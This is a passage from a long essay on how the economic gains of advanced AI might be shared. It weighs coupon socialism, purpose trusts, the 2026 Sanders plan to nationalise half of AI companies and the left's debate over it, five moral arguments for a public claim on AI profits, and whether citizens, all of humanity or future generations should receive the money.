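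Robin Hahnel, an economist who favours a democratically planned economy, criticises the scheme from the left in *A Future for Socialism*, a review of Roemer's book. He objects that Roemer offered examples of the pollution effect but no general proof. More seriously, he argues, workers would have no more say over their working lives than they do now, because managers and investment bankers would run the firms. He adds that skilled traders would gradually win the best shares from unskilled ones, and that the gain would be small, since by Roemer's own estimate equal shareholding would have raised the median income of Black Americans by only 2% in 1989.

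That last objection weakens as automation advances. In 1989 most income came from wages, which coupons would not have redistributed. In the 100-person economy after machines take over, equal shareholding would raise a non-owner's income twentyfold, from 0.15 to 3.

An elderly shareholder would prefer dollars now to a valuable share she can't leave to her children. If enough shareholders felt the same, they could buy into a firm and make it pay out everything it had as dividends until its shares were worthless. This would turn their coupons into dollars, which the rules forbid. Wright thought stopping this would take complex regulation and close monitoring of firms. Wonnell (1998), in *Roemer and Market Socialism*, expected perverse incentives for shareholders, firms and public officials.

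A purpose trust holds property for a cause rather than for named people, as most trusts do. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia put all the company's voting shares into such a trust. The family gave the other shares, 98% of the total, to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on protecting the environment. The company still makes profits, but no private shareholder can demand that it put them first.

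Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* suggests trusts as a way to own AI socially without giving one government all the power. The trusts could pursue different aims. One might run a model for medical research and another a model for schools. The essay appeals to socialists who doubt that a large public stake would produce good results while the very rich have so much political influence.

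A trust serves the public only if the public has some say in who the trustees are. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors, so they could follow a public purpose faithfully for decades while the public had no control over how they interpreted it. A purpose trust also has no shareholders or named beneficiaries who could take it to court. A state official or an elected body would need the power to remove trustees who neglected the purpose, which would bring back some of the political control that trusts are meant to avoid.

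### The dispute over nationalising AI

Sanders announced his plan in *The New York Times* on 1 June 2026, and people on the left immediately began arguing about it. Much of the argument appeared in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*.

In his Jacobin essay *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*, Dustin Guastella argues that the public should own AI because the public built it, through work the companies took without paying. He sees a bailout as a likely occasion for nationalisation. AI companies make up about a third of the American stock market, and investors plan to spend some $700 billion on the industry in 2026. If the boom collapses and taxpayers have to rescue the companies, he wants the government to take ownership in return, instead of repeating the bank rescues of 2008.

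Ben Burgis, in Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, thinks the case for going beyond Sanders's 50% is stronger than most people realise. He argues that executives who predict their products will destroy a huge share of all jobs can't easily complain that partial nationalisation is unfair. The bill also covers companies that make no such forecasts, such as the makers of chips and cooling equipment, and the argument works less well against them.

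Cecilia Rikap, an economist who studies the power of large technology companies, replied that ownership is not control. She wants new public institutions and "international, democratic control", and regards a purely American scheme as a "nationalist trap". Her objection about control applies even to full government ownership, because a ministry that held all of OpenAI's shares would still depend on the engineers who understood the models and on the companies that supplied the chips and data centres.

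Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* agrees with Rikap that the left too often treats democracy as a matter of who holds the shares. It argues that decisions about AI should belong to the people AI affects, rather than to executives, engineers, shareholders or even elected officials, and suggests asking how deeply AI affects each person. This principle is reasonable but hard to apply. A hospital's image-reading system affects the radiologists it replaces, the patients who get results sooner and the town whose electricity the data centre uses. Someone has to decide how much each group's vote counts, and elected legislatures usually settle such questions.

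Unlike these writers, who all want to put AI to better use, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* calls for a socialist movement against AI. It argues that workers can bargain for good wages because they know things their employers need, and that employers buy AI to get that knowledge more cheaply. Nationalising the labs would therefore change nothing, because every other employer would still use AI to replace skilled workers with cheaper ones.

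The argument is strong against a fund that depends on dividends, since the public would then profit from every worker its AI replaced. It is weaker against a public owner with full control, which could refuse to sell certain systems or make shorter hours a condition of using them. Marx's example of the loom suggests that the same machine can serve either purpose, but whether this is true of AI probably depends on the system. Translation software could give translators a shorter week under different owners, whereas software that times warehouse workers' toilet breaks has few uses those workers would choose.

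### Criticism from Trotskyists and communists

The harshest attacks came from small parties further left. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which speaks for a Trotskyist party, noted that within a week of Sanders's announcement Altman had endorsed the general idea and Trump had described his own version. It saw a "fusion of the capitalist state with the AI monopolies". It argued that the companies would keep pursuing profit, while workers would "own nothing, control nothing and decide nothing". The state would also have a reason to prop up the companies' share prices, so the fund would prepare the way for a bailout. Guastella puts the bailout first, as the moment to nationalise.

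The World Socialist Web Site calls for expropriating the technology companies and turning them into public utilities under workers' democratic control. Under its plan, nobody would lose a job to AI, and any productivity gains would go towards a much shorter working week on full pay, which is close to what Marx hoped for in 1858.

B. Cooper of the group Workers' Voice argues in *Bernie Sanders’ meeting with tech CEO sparks discussion on public ownership* that a wealth fund ties public services to share prices. If AI shares paid for health care, the government would have to either help the companies grow without limit or see its health budget shrink. Cooper thinks oil has already had this effect in Alaska and Norway, and demands complete public ownership of AI, land, industry, transport and the banks.

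These criticisms appeared before Sanders published his bill, which partly answers them by letting the fund's directors put worker welfare and safety ahead of profit. But workers would not elect the directors or the commission that chooses them. The bill also does not address the budget problem, which would arise under full state ownership too if public services depended on AI profits.

In *Nationalization*, published on the Communist Party USA's website, Case (2026) opposes nationalising AI, though not on the party's behalf. Case argues that AI is already international, so putting it under one state would encourage the rivalry between countries that makes it dangerous. Case would instead internationalise AI and its energy supply, and put the finance for both under public control.

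Case also doubts that the profits would last. In Marx's economics, only human labour creates new value, and profit comes out of that value. If AI replaced the workers, profit would have no source. A fund holding AI shares would then have nothing to pay out, and neither would a firm that had signed the Windfall Clause. Growiec and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result, that the owners of computers and robots end up with almost all income. The two theories differ more about prices than about who would be rich. Even if goods made by robots had no value in Marx's sense, the robots' owners would still own those goods, and everyone else would rely on the owners for them.

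Much of this quarrel stems from a disagreement about the state. Guastella, Burgis and Meyerson treat the American government as something voters can use, despite its present leaders. According to the World Socialist Web Site and Cooper, it serves the owners of capital whoever wins elections. Tortorici and Scholz take a middle position. They doubt that public agencies weakened by budget cuts and dependent on contractors could run AI, and expect the left to regain public authority only after it has built its own economic power.

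### A fund that owns every AI firm

These views differ on the following case. A democratic state sets up a fund that owns every AI company in the country, leaving no private shareholders. The fund's managers are instructed only to maximise profit, and they pay all of it out in equal dividends to every citizen.

Roemer would probably call this socialism, because citizens share the profits equally and managers have clear incentives. He cared so little about legal title that he advised socialists to drop the requirement that the people own the means of production. He would worry mainly about politicians interfering with the managers, which he wanted independent banks to prevent. Hahnel points out that the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had proposed a similar "social dividend" decades earlier.

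But Lange did not want public firms to set whatever price earned them the most, and an example shows why. Suppose the fund supplies an AI service to the 100-person economy at a cost of $10 a month per person. Everyone subscribes at a price of $10, and two people cancel for each dollar added to the price. The fund earns most at $35, when 50 subscribers bring in $1,250 of profit, or a dividend of $12.50 for everyone. The subscribers pay $25 more and get $12.50 back, so each is worse off by $12.50. The people who cancelled lose a service that was worth, on average, $12.50 more to them than it cost, so on average the dividend only offsets their loss. None of the profit goes abroad, yet the citizens would be better off, taken together, with the low price and no dividend. They can't instruct the fund to charge that price, even though they own everything and share all the profit.

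Marx would say no for a broader reason. In the cooperative society he described, producers would not sell their products to one another, and people would measure wealth in free time, which the managers of a profit-maximising fund have no reason to value.

Hahnel would also say no, since the AI companies' staff would still take orders from managers they hadn't chosen. So would the World Socialist Web Site, because it sees the state itself as the obstacle. The *Jacobin* writers who oppose AI would say no too, because the fund would earn more as AI replaced more workers. Harrington would say the state had nationalised the companies without socialising them.

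Under Wright's test, the answer depends on whether citizens can change the managers' instruction, which the case doesn't specify. The managers may behave the same way whether or not citizens have this power, until voters want a different rule. If the profit rule is fixed in the constitution, or only a minister can alter it, the arrangement is statist, though it pays generous dividends. If voters, acting through parties and associations they control, chose the rule and could replace it next year with a goal such as lower prices or safer models, the community makes the decisions as well as sharing the gains, and the fund meets the definition of common ownership.

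Full automation would also change which objections still apply. Hahnel objects that workers don't run their own workplaces, but an AI company that had automated its own work might have almost no workers. The people with a grievance would then be its users, its neighbours and those whose jobs it had replaced, and giving workers a vote in running the company would not help them.

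## Why anyone besides the owners has a claim on AI's gains

Voters who controlled a public AI fund could choose its prices and aims, but they would still need a reason for taking the companies from their present owners. Supporters of a pledge or a tax need a reason too. The owners of a firm that earned $5 trillion by selling something people wanted could fairly ask why they owe any of it to strangers. Socialists and longtermists have offered five main answers, which variously justify a voluntary gift, a compulsory tax, a lasting share of the income, or a share of control.

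### Built from everyone's knowledge

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, wrote that AI is "built on our collective intelligence", meaning the books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that companies used to train their models. He compares this store of knowledge to Norway's oil. Guastella's essay in Jacobin rests on the same idea. The argument has five steps:

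1. AI models get their abilities from knowledge that humanity produced together.
2. AI companies use this knowledge without paying for it.
3. Anyone who earns money from an unpaid input owes its suppliers part of the returns.
4. The public may collect on the suppliers' behalf.
5. AI companies therefore owe the public part of their returns.

Models learn from human work, but they also need other things. A summary of Jeffrey Depp's critique, the International Center for Law and Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, argues that the bill fails to distinguish available information from the technical work that makes it useful. Some of that work is very expensive. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal 2024) cites two estimates of what Google spent training its Gemini Ultra model, about $190 million without salaries and $630 million with them.

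Sanders could reply that the engineers would have had nothing to work on without the data. That is true, and it supports paying the public something, but it doesn't tell us how much. Suppose a model needs public knowledge, chips and engineers, and is worthless if any one of them is missing. The suppliers of each can say that the whole value depends on them, so their claims add up to 300%. An equal split gives the public a third. If we count the chips and engineers together as the company's contribution, the public gets half, which is Sanders's figure. If we instead count the investors' money as a fourth contribution, the public gets a quarter.

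AI developers paid the programming forum Stack Overflow for access to its users' answers, so the claim that companies paid nothing is too broad. Stack Overflow's terms of service treated those answers as the company's property. Furendal still thinks the users have a reasonable complaint, because most of them agreed to the terms before the idea of training data was widely known.

Ilya Somin, a law professor, disputes that using an unpaid input creates a debt. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), he points out that houses, cars and refrigerators all depend on knowledge that earlier people built up, so the same reasoning could justify confiscating almost anything. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, whom Furendal quotes, in effect accepts that the reasoning applies this broadly. He regards the taxes that would fund a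 basic income as fees that producers owe for using what everyone has inherited. This makes the argument consistent, but it then supports taxing high incomes in general and gives no reason to single out AI.

Refrigerator makers used physics without putting physicists out of work, whereas a translation model competes with the translators who unknowingly trained it. This difference might matter, but the translators' complaint is about lost income, and they would have lost just as much if the model had learned entirely from machine-written text.

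It is also unclear who supplies the data. Some suppliers are easy to identify, such as the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski, whose fantasy pictures early image generators often imitated. Companies could pay people like him for a licence, as Adobe has paid people for short videos of everyday actions. But most people's data is worth almost nothing by itself, and users who sell theirs through specialist firms typically earn $5 to $15 a month. Furendal therefore treats the data as a commons, a resource that everyone holds jointly, and argues that companies have fenced it off.

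Furendal also considers a sceptic's objection that one company's use of data leaves it available to others. On this view, data is less like a field than like a stream on which a company builds a power station, since the water flows on and anyone else may build another. He replies that the companies took the data when it was unusually cheap and plentiful, and that AI-generated text and failing news sites will leave later developers with worse material. Models have kept improving quickly since he wrote, which weakens his warning that developers would run short of data, though newcomers might still have to pay more than the first companies did.

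Many of the contributors are also foreign or dead. Rutkowski would get nothing from a fund for US residents, and Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026) stresses that the training material came from around the world. Somin adds that confiscation would not help even Americans whose work the companies used illegally, and that they would do better to sue for damages. Sanders's argument is strongest if everyone alive has inherited humanity's knowledge in common, but in that case people outside the US are heirs too.

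If the argument succeeds, it supports a tax or a share of income. People's Policy Project restates Sanders's premise as payment for an input, and suppliers of inputs are normally paid without getting a vote. Furendal likewise concludes that the data argument shows a need for compensation but not for a change of ownership. Current Affairs' *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism* goes further, holding that no individual can ethically own a chatbot because everyone produced it. But everyone also produced the English language, and publishers still own the dictionaries they make from it. To argue from contribution to control, a socialist would have to show that the public owned the knowledge before the companies used it, since an owner could have refused permission or set conditions. But much of that knowledge belonged to particular authors or to nobody.

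### Exploitation without workers

An older socialist argument starts from work:

1. Profit comes from labour that employers don't pay for.
2. People have a right to what their labour produces.
3. Employers therefore owe their profits to their workers.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that the right to the product of one's labour is an awkward principle for socialists, because people who can't work produce nothing and so could claim nothing. After full automation, almost everyone would be in that position.

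Automation also undermines the claim that profit comes from unpaid labour. *A progress report on Marxian economic theory* (Yoshihara 2016) surveys attempts to state the claim mathematically. In the classic version, by the economist Nobuo Okishio, employers exploit workers if a day's wage buys goods that took less than a day of labour to make. Okishio proved in 1963 that, in a simple economy, profits are positive exactly when this happens.

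Suppose growing a bushel of corn takes half a bushel of seed and a quarter of a day's work. Growing the seed also took work, so if a bushel contains v days of labour, then v = 0.5v + 0.25, which gives v = 0.5. A worker paid a bushel a day therefore works half the day for herself and half for the owner. The owner spends 0.75 bushels (0.5 on seed and 0.25 on wages) to get one bushel, and so makes a profit of 33%.

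Now suppose robots that cost nothing to run do the work. The owner spends only the half bushel of seed, so profit rises to 100%. Profit is then at its highest even though exploitation in Okishio's sense has disappeared, because nobody does unpaid work. The models that Yoshihara describes exclude this case by assuming that production always needs some labour.

John Roemer, the economist behind coupon socialism, moved the idea of exploitation from labour to property. Roemer (1992), in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, restated his test, which imagines a group leaving society. The rest of society exploits the group if three things are true:

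- The group would be better off if it left with an equal share per head of society's productive assets.
- Everyone else would be worse off if they left with their own equal share.
- Everyone else would also be worse off if the group left with only what it owns now.

The hypothetical economy of 100 people meets all three conditions when labour still earns 5% of output. If the 90 non-owners took nine tenths of the machines, their income would rise from 0.15 to about 3 each, and the ten owners' income would fall from 28.65 to about 3 each. If the 90 left the economy with only their ability to work, the owners would lose a little, because the machines still need some labour.

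Once the machines need no labour, the owners receive the whole 300 and the 90 non-owners get nothing. An equal division would now help the 90 even more. But the owners would lose nothing if the 90 left and took nothing with them, since the 90 neither work for them nor have money to spend. So by Roemer's test, exploitation ends when the non-owners lose their last income. He couldn't simply drop the requirement that the owners gain from the others' presence, because a rich island would then count as exploiting a poor one it had never traded with.

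Erik Olin Wright distinguished exploiters, who need the people they exploit and so have some reason to keep them alive and fairly content, from other oppressors, who would be better off if their victims disappeared. By removing owners' need for workers, full automation could end exploitation but leave people in a worse position than before.

Roemer had already suggested a way to include such people. Roemer (1985), in *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?*, proposed that exploitation should mean the effects of "an unjust inequality in the distribution of productive assets and resources". The argument then becomes:

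1. The present distribution of productive assets is unjust.
2. Owners have no right to the extra income that an unjust distribution gives them.
3. They therefore owe it to the people with less than a fair share.

This version doesn't mention labour, so it can still apply after automation, but it depends entirely on showing that the distribution is unjust. In one of Roemer's examples, Andrea has a big machine and Bob a small one, and she lives on the profit from hiring him. Roemer calls this exploitation only because he assumes that the machines were unfairly distributed to begin with. If Andrea had built hers in the evenings while Bob rested, it might not be exploitation. AI companies' shareholders include founders, heirs and teachers saving for a pension, and the case for calling them exploiters is stronger for some than for others.

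Yoshihara describes how Cohen, Wright and Nicholas Vrousalis resisted Roemer's move and defended a theory of exploitation based on labour. Their view may better explain what is wrong with a sweatshop, but it gives people whom nobody employs little basis for a claim on AI's gains.

If the distribution of assets is unjust, the natural remedy is to divide the assets or their income. A gift is the wrong remedy because people would receive their fair share as if it were generosity. Equal shares would carry equal votes unless the law removed the voting rights, but Roemer's argument doesn't require workers to run their own firms.

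### Land, energy and minerals

Data centres stand on land and use electricity, and their chips contain metals from the ground. Nobody created any of these natural resources, which is the basis of another argument:

1. Nobody made the natural world.
2. Anyone who claims exclusive ownership of part of it must justify this to the people it excludes.
3. AI's owners cannot justify keeping all the income that comes from natural resources.
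4. They therefore owe everyone else a share.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick accepted that private ownership needs a justification. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he offered one by adapting a condition from John Locke, known as the proviso. Under Nozick's version, a person may take something that nobody owns as long as this leaves others no worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. Anyone who makes others worse off can satisfy the condition by compensating them.

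The proviso requires very little of an AI company. Nozick didn't count the harm that a seller suffers when someone uses newly acquired materials to compete with him, so a fall in wages from 0.6 to 0.15 would not in itself violate it. He also argued that a medical researcher who makes a new drug from plentiful ingredients may charge whatever he likes, because others are no worse off than if he had never made it. The owner of the only water hole left in a desert may not. A lab that trains a model resembles the researcher, while a firm that bought up all of a region's land and electricity would be more like the owner of the water hole.

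Even so, Nozick's theory would require some payment after full automation. Suppose a person could earn 0.1 by farming and gathering on unowned land. A non-owner with an income of 0.15 would have no complaint. If her income fell to zero and no unowned land was left to farm, the landowners would owe her 0.1, a sixth of her old wage.

Cohen replied in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick compares private ownership only with leaving the land open to everyone. Suppose two people share an open field, and each grows 10 bushels. One of them fences it off, organises the work better and raises the harvest to 40. He pays the other 11 and keeps 29. This satisfies the proviso, because the hired man has gained a bushel. But the hired man might have fenced the field himself and kept the 29, or they might have owned it jointly and taken 20 each. Nozick gives no good reason why the person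 who got there first should keep nearly all the gain. The hired man also takes orders now, which the proviso doesn't count as a loss.

Cohen asked why we should assume that the world began with no owner rather than belonging to everyone jointly. He imagined two people, Able and Infirm, who jointly own all the land. Only Able can work, but he needs Infirm's permission to use the land, so he has to offer Infirm a good share. People whom AI had made unemployable would be in Infirm's position, and joint ownership would give them the bargaining power that their labour no longer provided.

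If nature were jointly owned and everyone had a veto over every use of it, nobody could plant a field without asking the whole world. Locke remarked that people would have starved waiting for consent. Cohen himself recognised that such a veto would leave Able with little real freedom. Majority voting would be more practical, but the minority would lose its veto.

Thomas Paine proposed a more modest remedy in the 1790s. Landowners would keep the value of their improvements but owe the community for the land itself, and the money would pay for a grant to everyone at 21. If natural resources earned a tenth of the 285 that goes to capital in the 100-person economy, dividing that tenth equally would give each person 0.285. A non-owner's income would nearly triple, from 0.15 to 0.435, which is still below the old wage of 0.6. The argument would be stronger if robots made everything else cheap and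 left land and energy as the main scarcities.

Paine's version supports taxing land and resources and making equal payments to everyone. Cohen's reply can support giving people a share of control, because joint owners decide how to use what they own. A longtermist who isn't a strict libertarian could accept either without believing that employers exploit workers.

### What an extra dollar does

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an extra dollar adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's. This is the principle of diminishing marginal utility, and it leads to redistribution in four steps:

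1. Money does more good for people who have less of it.
2. Moving money from rich to poor doesn't destroy more value than it creates.
3. People with money to spare ought to use it where it does the most good.
4. AI's owners ought therefore to give up part of their gains.

Economists often represent welfare by the logarithm of income. On that assumption, doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good, and an extra dollar is worth 1 ÷ income. In the automated economy, a dollar is therefore worth 191 times as much to a non-owner with an income of 0.15 as to an owner with an income of 28.65.

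If each of the ten owners gives up 1 and the 90 non-owners split the total equally, each non-owner's income rises by 0.111, from 0.15 to 0.261.

Gain to non-owners: 90 × ln(0.261 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 49.9

Loss to owners: 10 × ln(28.65 ÷ 27.65) ≈ 0.36

The transfer does about 140 times as much good as harm. If 99% of the money disappeared on the way, it would still do nearly twice as much good as harm.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the main economic objection, that people may work and invest less if they expect to lose what they earn. The logarithmic formula gives this objection surprisingly little weight. By this measure, an equal society with a total output of 26 would be slightly better than the unequal one with 300, even though each person would have only 0.26, less than half the old wage. Anyone who finds that hard to believe can treat the formula as a rough guide. The conclusion would hold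 for a small transfer under much weaker assumptions.

The moral premise is easier to doubt. A healthy person's second kidney might do far more good in someone else's body, but few people think a patient who needs it has a right to it. Nozick would say the same about fairly acquired money. Many effective altruists believe the rich have a strong duty to give, but a duty to do good with money doesn't by itself give any particular person a claim to it.

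The argument doesn't require public control or any particular legal form either. A gift, a tax or a public fund is acceptable if it gets the money to people who need it. O'Keefe gave a practical reason for preferring the pledge, that charities tend to spend money more effectively than governments. Socialists can accept the argument's premise about poverty, and "to each according to his needs" would often lead to the same payments. But a longtermist who asks where money does the most good may decide to spend it on preventing a pandemic in 2080, and a warehouse worker who lost her job to a robot would then get nothing.

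### Paid for the risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's common good principle requires advanced AI to benefit all of humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, adds that it helps to agree early to cooperate, while nobody yet knows who will gain most.

Later work on policy for advanced AI, which an online summary called *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* describes, gives a reason based on fairness:

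1. Developing advanced AI puts everyone at risk of catastrophe.
2. Most people have not agreed to take this risk.
3. Whoever forces a risk on others owes them a share of any reward.
4. Everyone should therefore share in the benefits of advanced AI.

The argument has no force for people who think the danger is imaginary. But Sanders, a democratic socialist, shares this concern with the best-known writer on superintelligence. His essay warns that AI smarter than humans could come to act independently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences".

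The duty to share the reward is more doubtful. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, and we make them buy insurance and obey speed limits, but we don't give pedestrians a share of a taxi firm's profits. One reply is that most pedestrians also drive or take taxis, so over time the risks and benefits roughly balance. A farmer in Malawi bears risks from AI but doesn't put anyone else at risk by training models, so her risks and benefits don't balance unless someone pays her.

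Payment is also a strange remedy for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect it. The farmer could only receive a reward for having survived. If each of eight billion people wanted $1,000 to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a developer would owe $8 trillion, more than the $5 trillion annual profit in the Windfall Clause's example. A company that couldn't afford to buy everyone's consent would have to reduce the risk or go ahead without asking.

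For this reason the argument supports a share of control at least as well as a share of income. People whose lives are put at risk will want the right to refuse before they discuss compensation. Furendal draws on the political theorist Robert Dahl, who argued that the case for democracy in government applies to businesses too, and on the idea that people should have a say in decisions that apply to them. Somin thinks a government monopoly would make dangerous AI more dangerous by concentrating power in politicians. His objection counts against some forms of public control, but a legal right to stop a reckless project doesn't require the government to own the company.

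For harms less drastic than extinction, a tax might be enough. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) recommend taxing energy to make AI companies pay for the social disruption they cause. A company would then owe money for the harm it does, even if it made no profit.

### A right or a good use of money

Appeals to fairness don't neatly separate socialists from longtermists. The shared-risk argument, which gives everyone a claim in fairness, comes from a writer whom longtermists admire, while Marx thought it was a mistake to base a socialist programme on fair distribution. In practice, though, Guastella and Sanders write as if the public were recovering its own property, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues mostly list good results of a voluntary promise, such as less poverty and a more stable society.

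Much of this difference disappears once a company has signed a binding pledge. The distributor can sue for its $488 billion whether the firm signed out of generosity or guilt. If the distributor is a trust with every living person as a beneficiary, people who had no legal claim before will gain one.

However, a contract binds only the firms that sign it. A firm that refuses may deserve criticism, but it owes nothing if sharing the money is merely a good way to use its profits. If the public has a right to the money, a legislature can collect it from every firm, and nobody should have to thank the owners for paying.

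The two views can also lead to very different amounts. The online notes on AI policy suggest that 0.00001% of a future economy's output might be enough to give every human an income of $40,000. With eight billion people, that assumes a world economy about 27 million times as large as today's. Someone who cares about need might be satisfied with this, because more money would add little to anyone's welfare, but someone who believes that humanity is an equal co-owner of the machines would want to know who was keeping the rest.

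Whether humanity's share is a charitable gift or a right also matters when the terms are renegotiated. When OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its claim on all profits above the cap for 26% of the company, its board could defend the deal by arguing that the new stake would probably do more good. That defence is enough if the board was managing a charitable gift. But if those profits belonged to humanity by right, the board was selling other people's property and would have needed their permission, even if the price was good.

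## Who should receive the gains: citizens, humanity or future people

Sanders argues that companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, but his bill would pay only US residents. Cappelletti (2026), in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, quotes the promise that the benefits "will be shared by the American people". O'Keefe and colleagues designed their pledge to benefit the whole world, though it would leave the companies in private hands. The narrower scope of Sanders's bill is surprising for a socialist proposal, since socialists have called on the workers of all countries to unite since 1848.

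If the Sanders fund were worth the estimated $7 trillion, it could spend $350 billion a year before costs. How much each person received would depend on who was included.

| Who shares the $350 billion | Number of people | Each receives per year |
|---|---|---|
| US residents | 340 million | $1,030 |
| Everyone in the world | 8.3 billion | $42 |
| The world's poorest billion | 1 billion | $350 |

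The $1,030 would raise the income of an American on $40,000 by less than 3%. The $42 would raise the income of someone living on $2 a day by nearly 6%, and $350 would raise it by almost half.

### A global pledge or a national tax

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax has advantages over their pledge, because elected governments often have a better claim than a private body to distribute the money and more power to collect it. But a national tax mostly benefits the country that levies it, and the companies most likely to earn a windfall are in rich countries. Every other country would have to find its own way to tax a foreign company.

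People in poor countries may have the most to lose from AI, because these countries have often industrialised by offering cheap labour. Bangladesh would lose its garment factories if robots in Ohio could sew shirts for less than workers in Dhaka, and the profits would go to the robots' owners. A dividend paid only to Americans would compensate people in Ohio but not the garment workers in Dhaka.

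The pledge is also more practical than a global tax, which no government can levy today, because a company can sign a contract this year. If governments waited to tax a company until it had made trillions, it could spend some of that money lobbying against the tax.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not want the pledge to block a better system. A contract cannot stop a government from taxing the signatory, and they tentatively suggest that a well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy should replace the pledge, so that the company doesn't pay twice, but that a badly designed national tax should not. They think this distinction would be very hard to write into the contract, so they propose that a company could ask an independent global body to release it from the pledge. That body would have to judge elected legislatures' laws on behalf of foreigners who had no vote in them, and the legislatures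 might well ignore its rulings.

A national fund and a global pledge could also conflict. In the Windfall Clause's example, a company owes the world $488 billion a year. If the Sanders fund owned half of that company, it would in effect bear $244 billion of the cost, or about $718 a year for each US resident at today's population. The contract would still bind the company, but American voters would have a reason to want it cancelled.

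### The nationalist trap

The economist Cecilia Rikap says an American scheme falls into a "nationalist trap", partly on grounds of fairness. As Jacobin reports her argument, people everywhere supplied the data, so such a scheme would wrong the rest of the world a second time. The proposal in Guastella's Jacobin essay is open to this objection, because Guastella credits AI to "the collective work of humanity" but would make only Americans its owners.

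Public ownership could also give citizens a reason to overcharge foreigners. In the earlier example of a public fund that sells an AI service costing $10 a month, a price of $35 left its 100 citizens worse off overall, even though they received all the profit. If a second country of 100 people buys the service on the same terms, the fund's profit doubles to $2,500 and each citizen's dividend rises to $25. Citizens who subscribe now break even, because they pay $25 above cost and get $25 back. Those who cancel gain $12.50 on average. The citizens would therefore vote for the high price, while the foreigners would lose a total of $1,875 a month. If the fund could set separate prices, its citizens would gain even more by charging themselves $10 and foreigners $35.

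The foreigners could escape by using another supplier, if they had one. In *Why Countries Must Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (Marx, 2025), a podcast hosted by the journalist Paris Marx, Rikap warned that countries already depend too heavily on American technology companies.

The best reply to Rikap is that only states can compel companies to pay. Congress can tax OpenAI, but there is no world parliament to do so, and the "international, democratic control" she wants would need the US government's consent. People without a state of their own are in a weak position. During the development of the atomic bomb, the mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo. O'Keefe and colleagues recount that in 1946 the company, worried about criticism and nationalisation, offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in the colony, worth between $22 million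 and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese had no power to overrule him.

This reply shows that a state has to collect the money, but not that its citizens should keep all of it. If Congress sent a tenth of the $350 billion abroad, each American would get $927 instead of $1,030, and each of the world's poorest billion people $35. Voters might refuse even that. Governments regularly choose domestic projects over foreign ones that would do more good for the same money.

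O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a more ambitious alternative to their own plan, a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone in the world votes that nobody could sell. This comes closer to Rikap's demand than the Sanders bill does, but the shares would be extremely expensive, and company boards often have defences against any buyer who acquires as little as 10% to 15%. Another option is to let investors from every country buy shares in the company that builds AGI, but this would do nothing for people without savings. A commenter on *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* objects that it would also legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who the commenter believes have made the world less safe.

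Longtermists have their own reasons to distrust a purely national scheme. *How to make the future better* recommends preventing any single country from dominating the world after AGI, since even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needed people to work or fight. It considers several remedies, including a multilateral AGI project and a larger role for other democracies in making chips. Involving more countries in chipmaking would also help spread the gains, because a country that supplied essential equipment could demand a share in return.

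*How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* takes as a model Intelsat, the US-led international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. However, a country with superintelligent AI might not need partners, whereas a satellite network needs them to send and receive signals abroad.

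### People who are not born yet

O'Keefe and colleagues' case for the pledge relies partly on shareholders discounting the distant future more than society should. At the paper's discount rate, a shareholder values a dollar owed in 41 years at 1.3 cents today. That makes sense for a debt, because she could invest 1.3 cents now and expect to have the dollar when it falls due.

An entrenched concentration of wealth and power is different, because delaying it would barely reduce the total harm. If a few owners of AI took control of the economy in 2030 and kept it until the year 3000, the harm would last 970 years. If they took control in 2060, it would last 940 years. The 30-year delay reduces the harm by about 3%, but an investor's discount rate would make the harm look 96% smaller.

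The argument depends on how long the concentration would last. If voters or rivals had a 5% chance of breaking it up each year, it would last about 20 years on average, and preventing it would be worth much less. The argument also does not show that a public body should value money in 2060 as highly as money today, since governments can invest too.

The Windfall Clause doesn't guarantee future people any of the money. One of its possible distributors, a panel of experts, "could or could not" take their welfare into account, depending on what was politically feasible. Another, the trust for everyone alive, could invest for later beneficiaries. Norway makes a firmer commitment by treating its oil fund as savings for current and future generations.

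The payout rate determines how a fund divides its income between generations. If a $7 trillion fund earned 4% a year after inflation, a 5% payout, as in the Sanders bill, would shrink it by about 1% a year. A 3% payout, like Norway's, would let it grow by about 1% a year. With a constant population, the 5% rule would pay each US resident $1,030 a year at first and about $620 a year after 50 years. The 3% rule would start at about $620 and reach about $1,020 over the same period, with its payments overtaking those of the 5% rule after 26 years.

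The lower payout is not obviously fairer. If AI made people ten times richer by 2076, the lower payout would take money from poor people today and give it to much richer people in the future. Longtermists tend to worry less about how much money future people will inherit than about whether they will exist and who will have power over them.

### Dividing the resources of space

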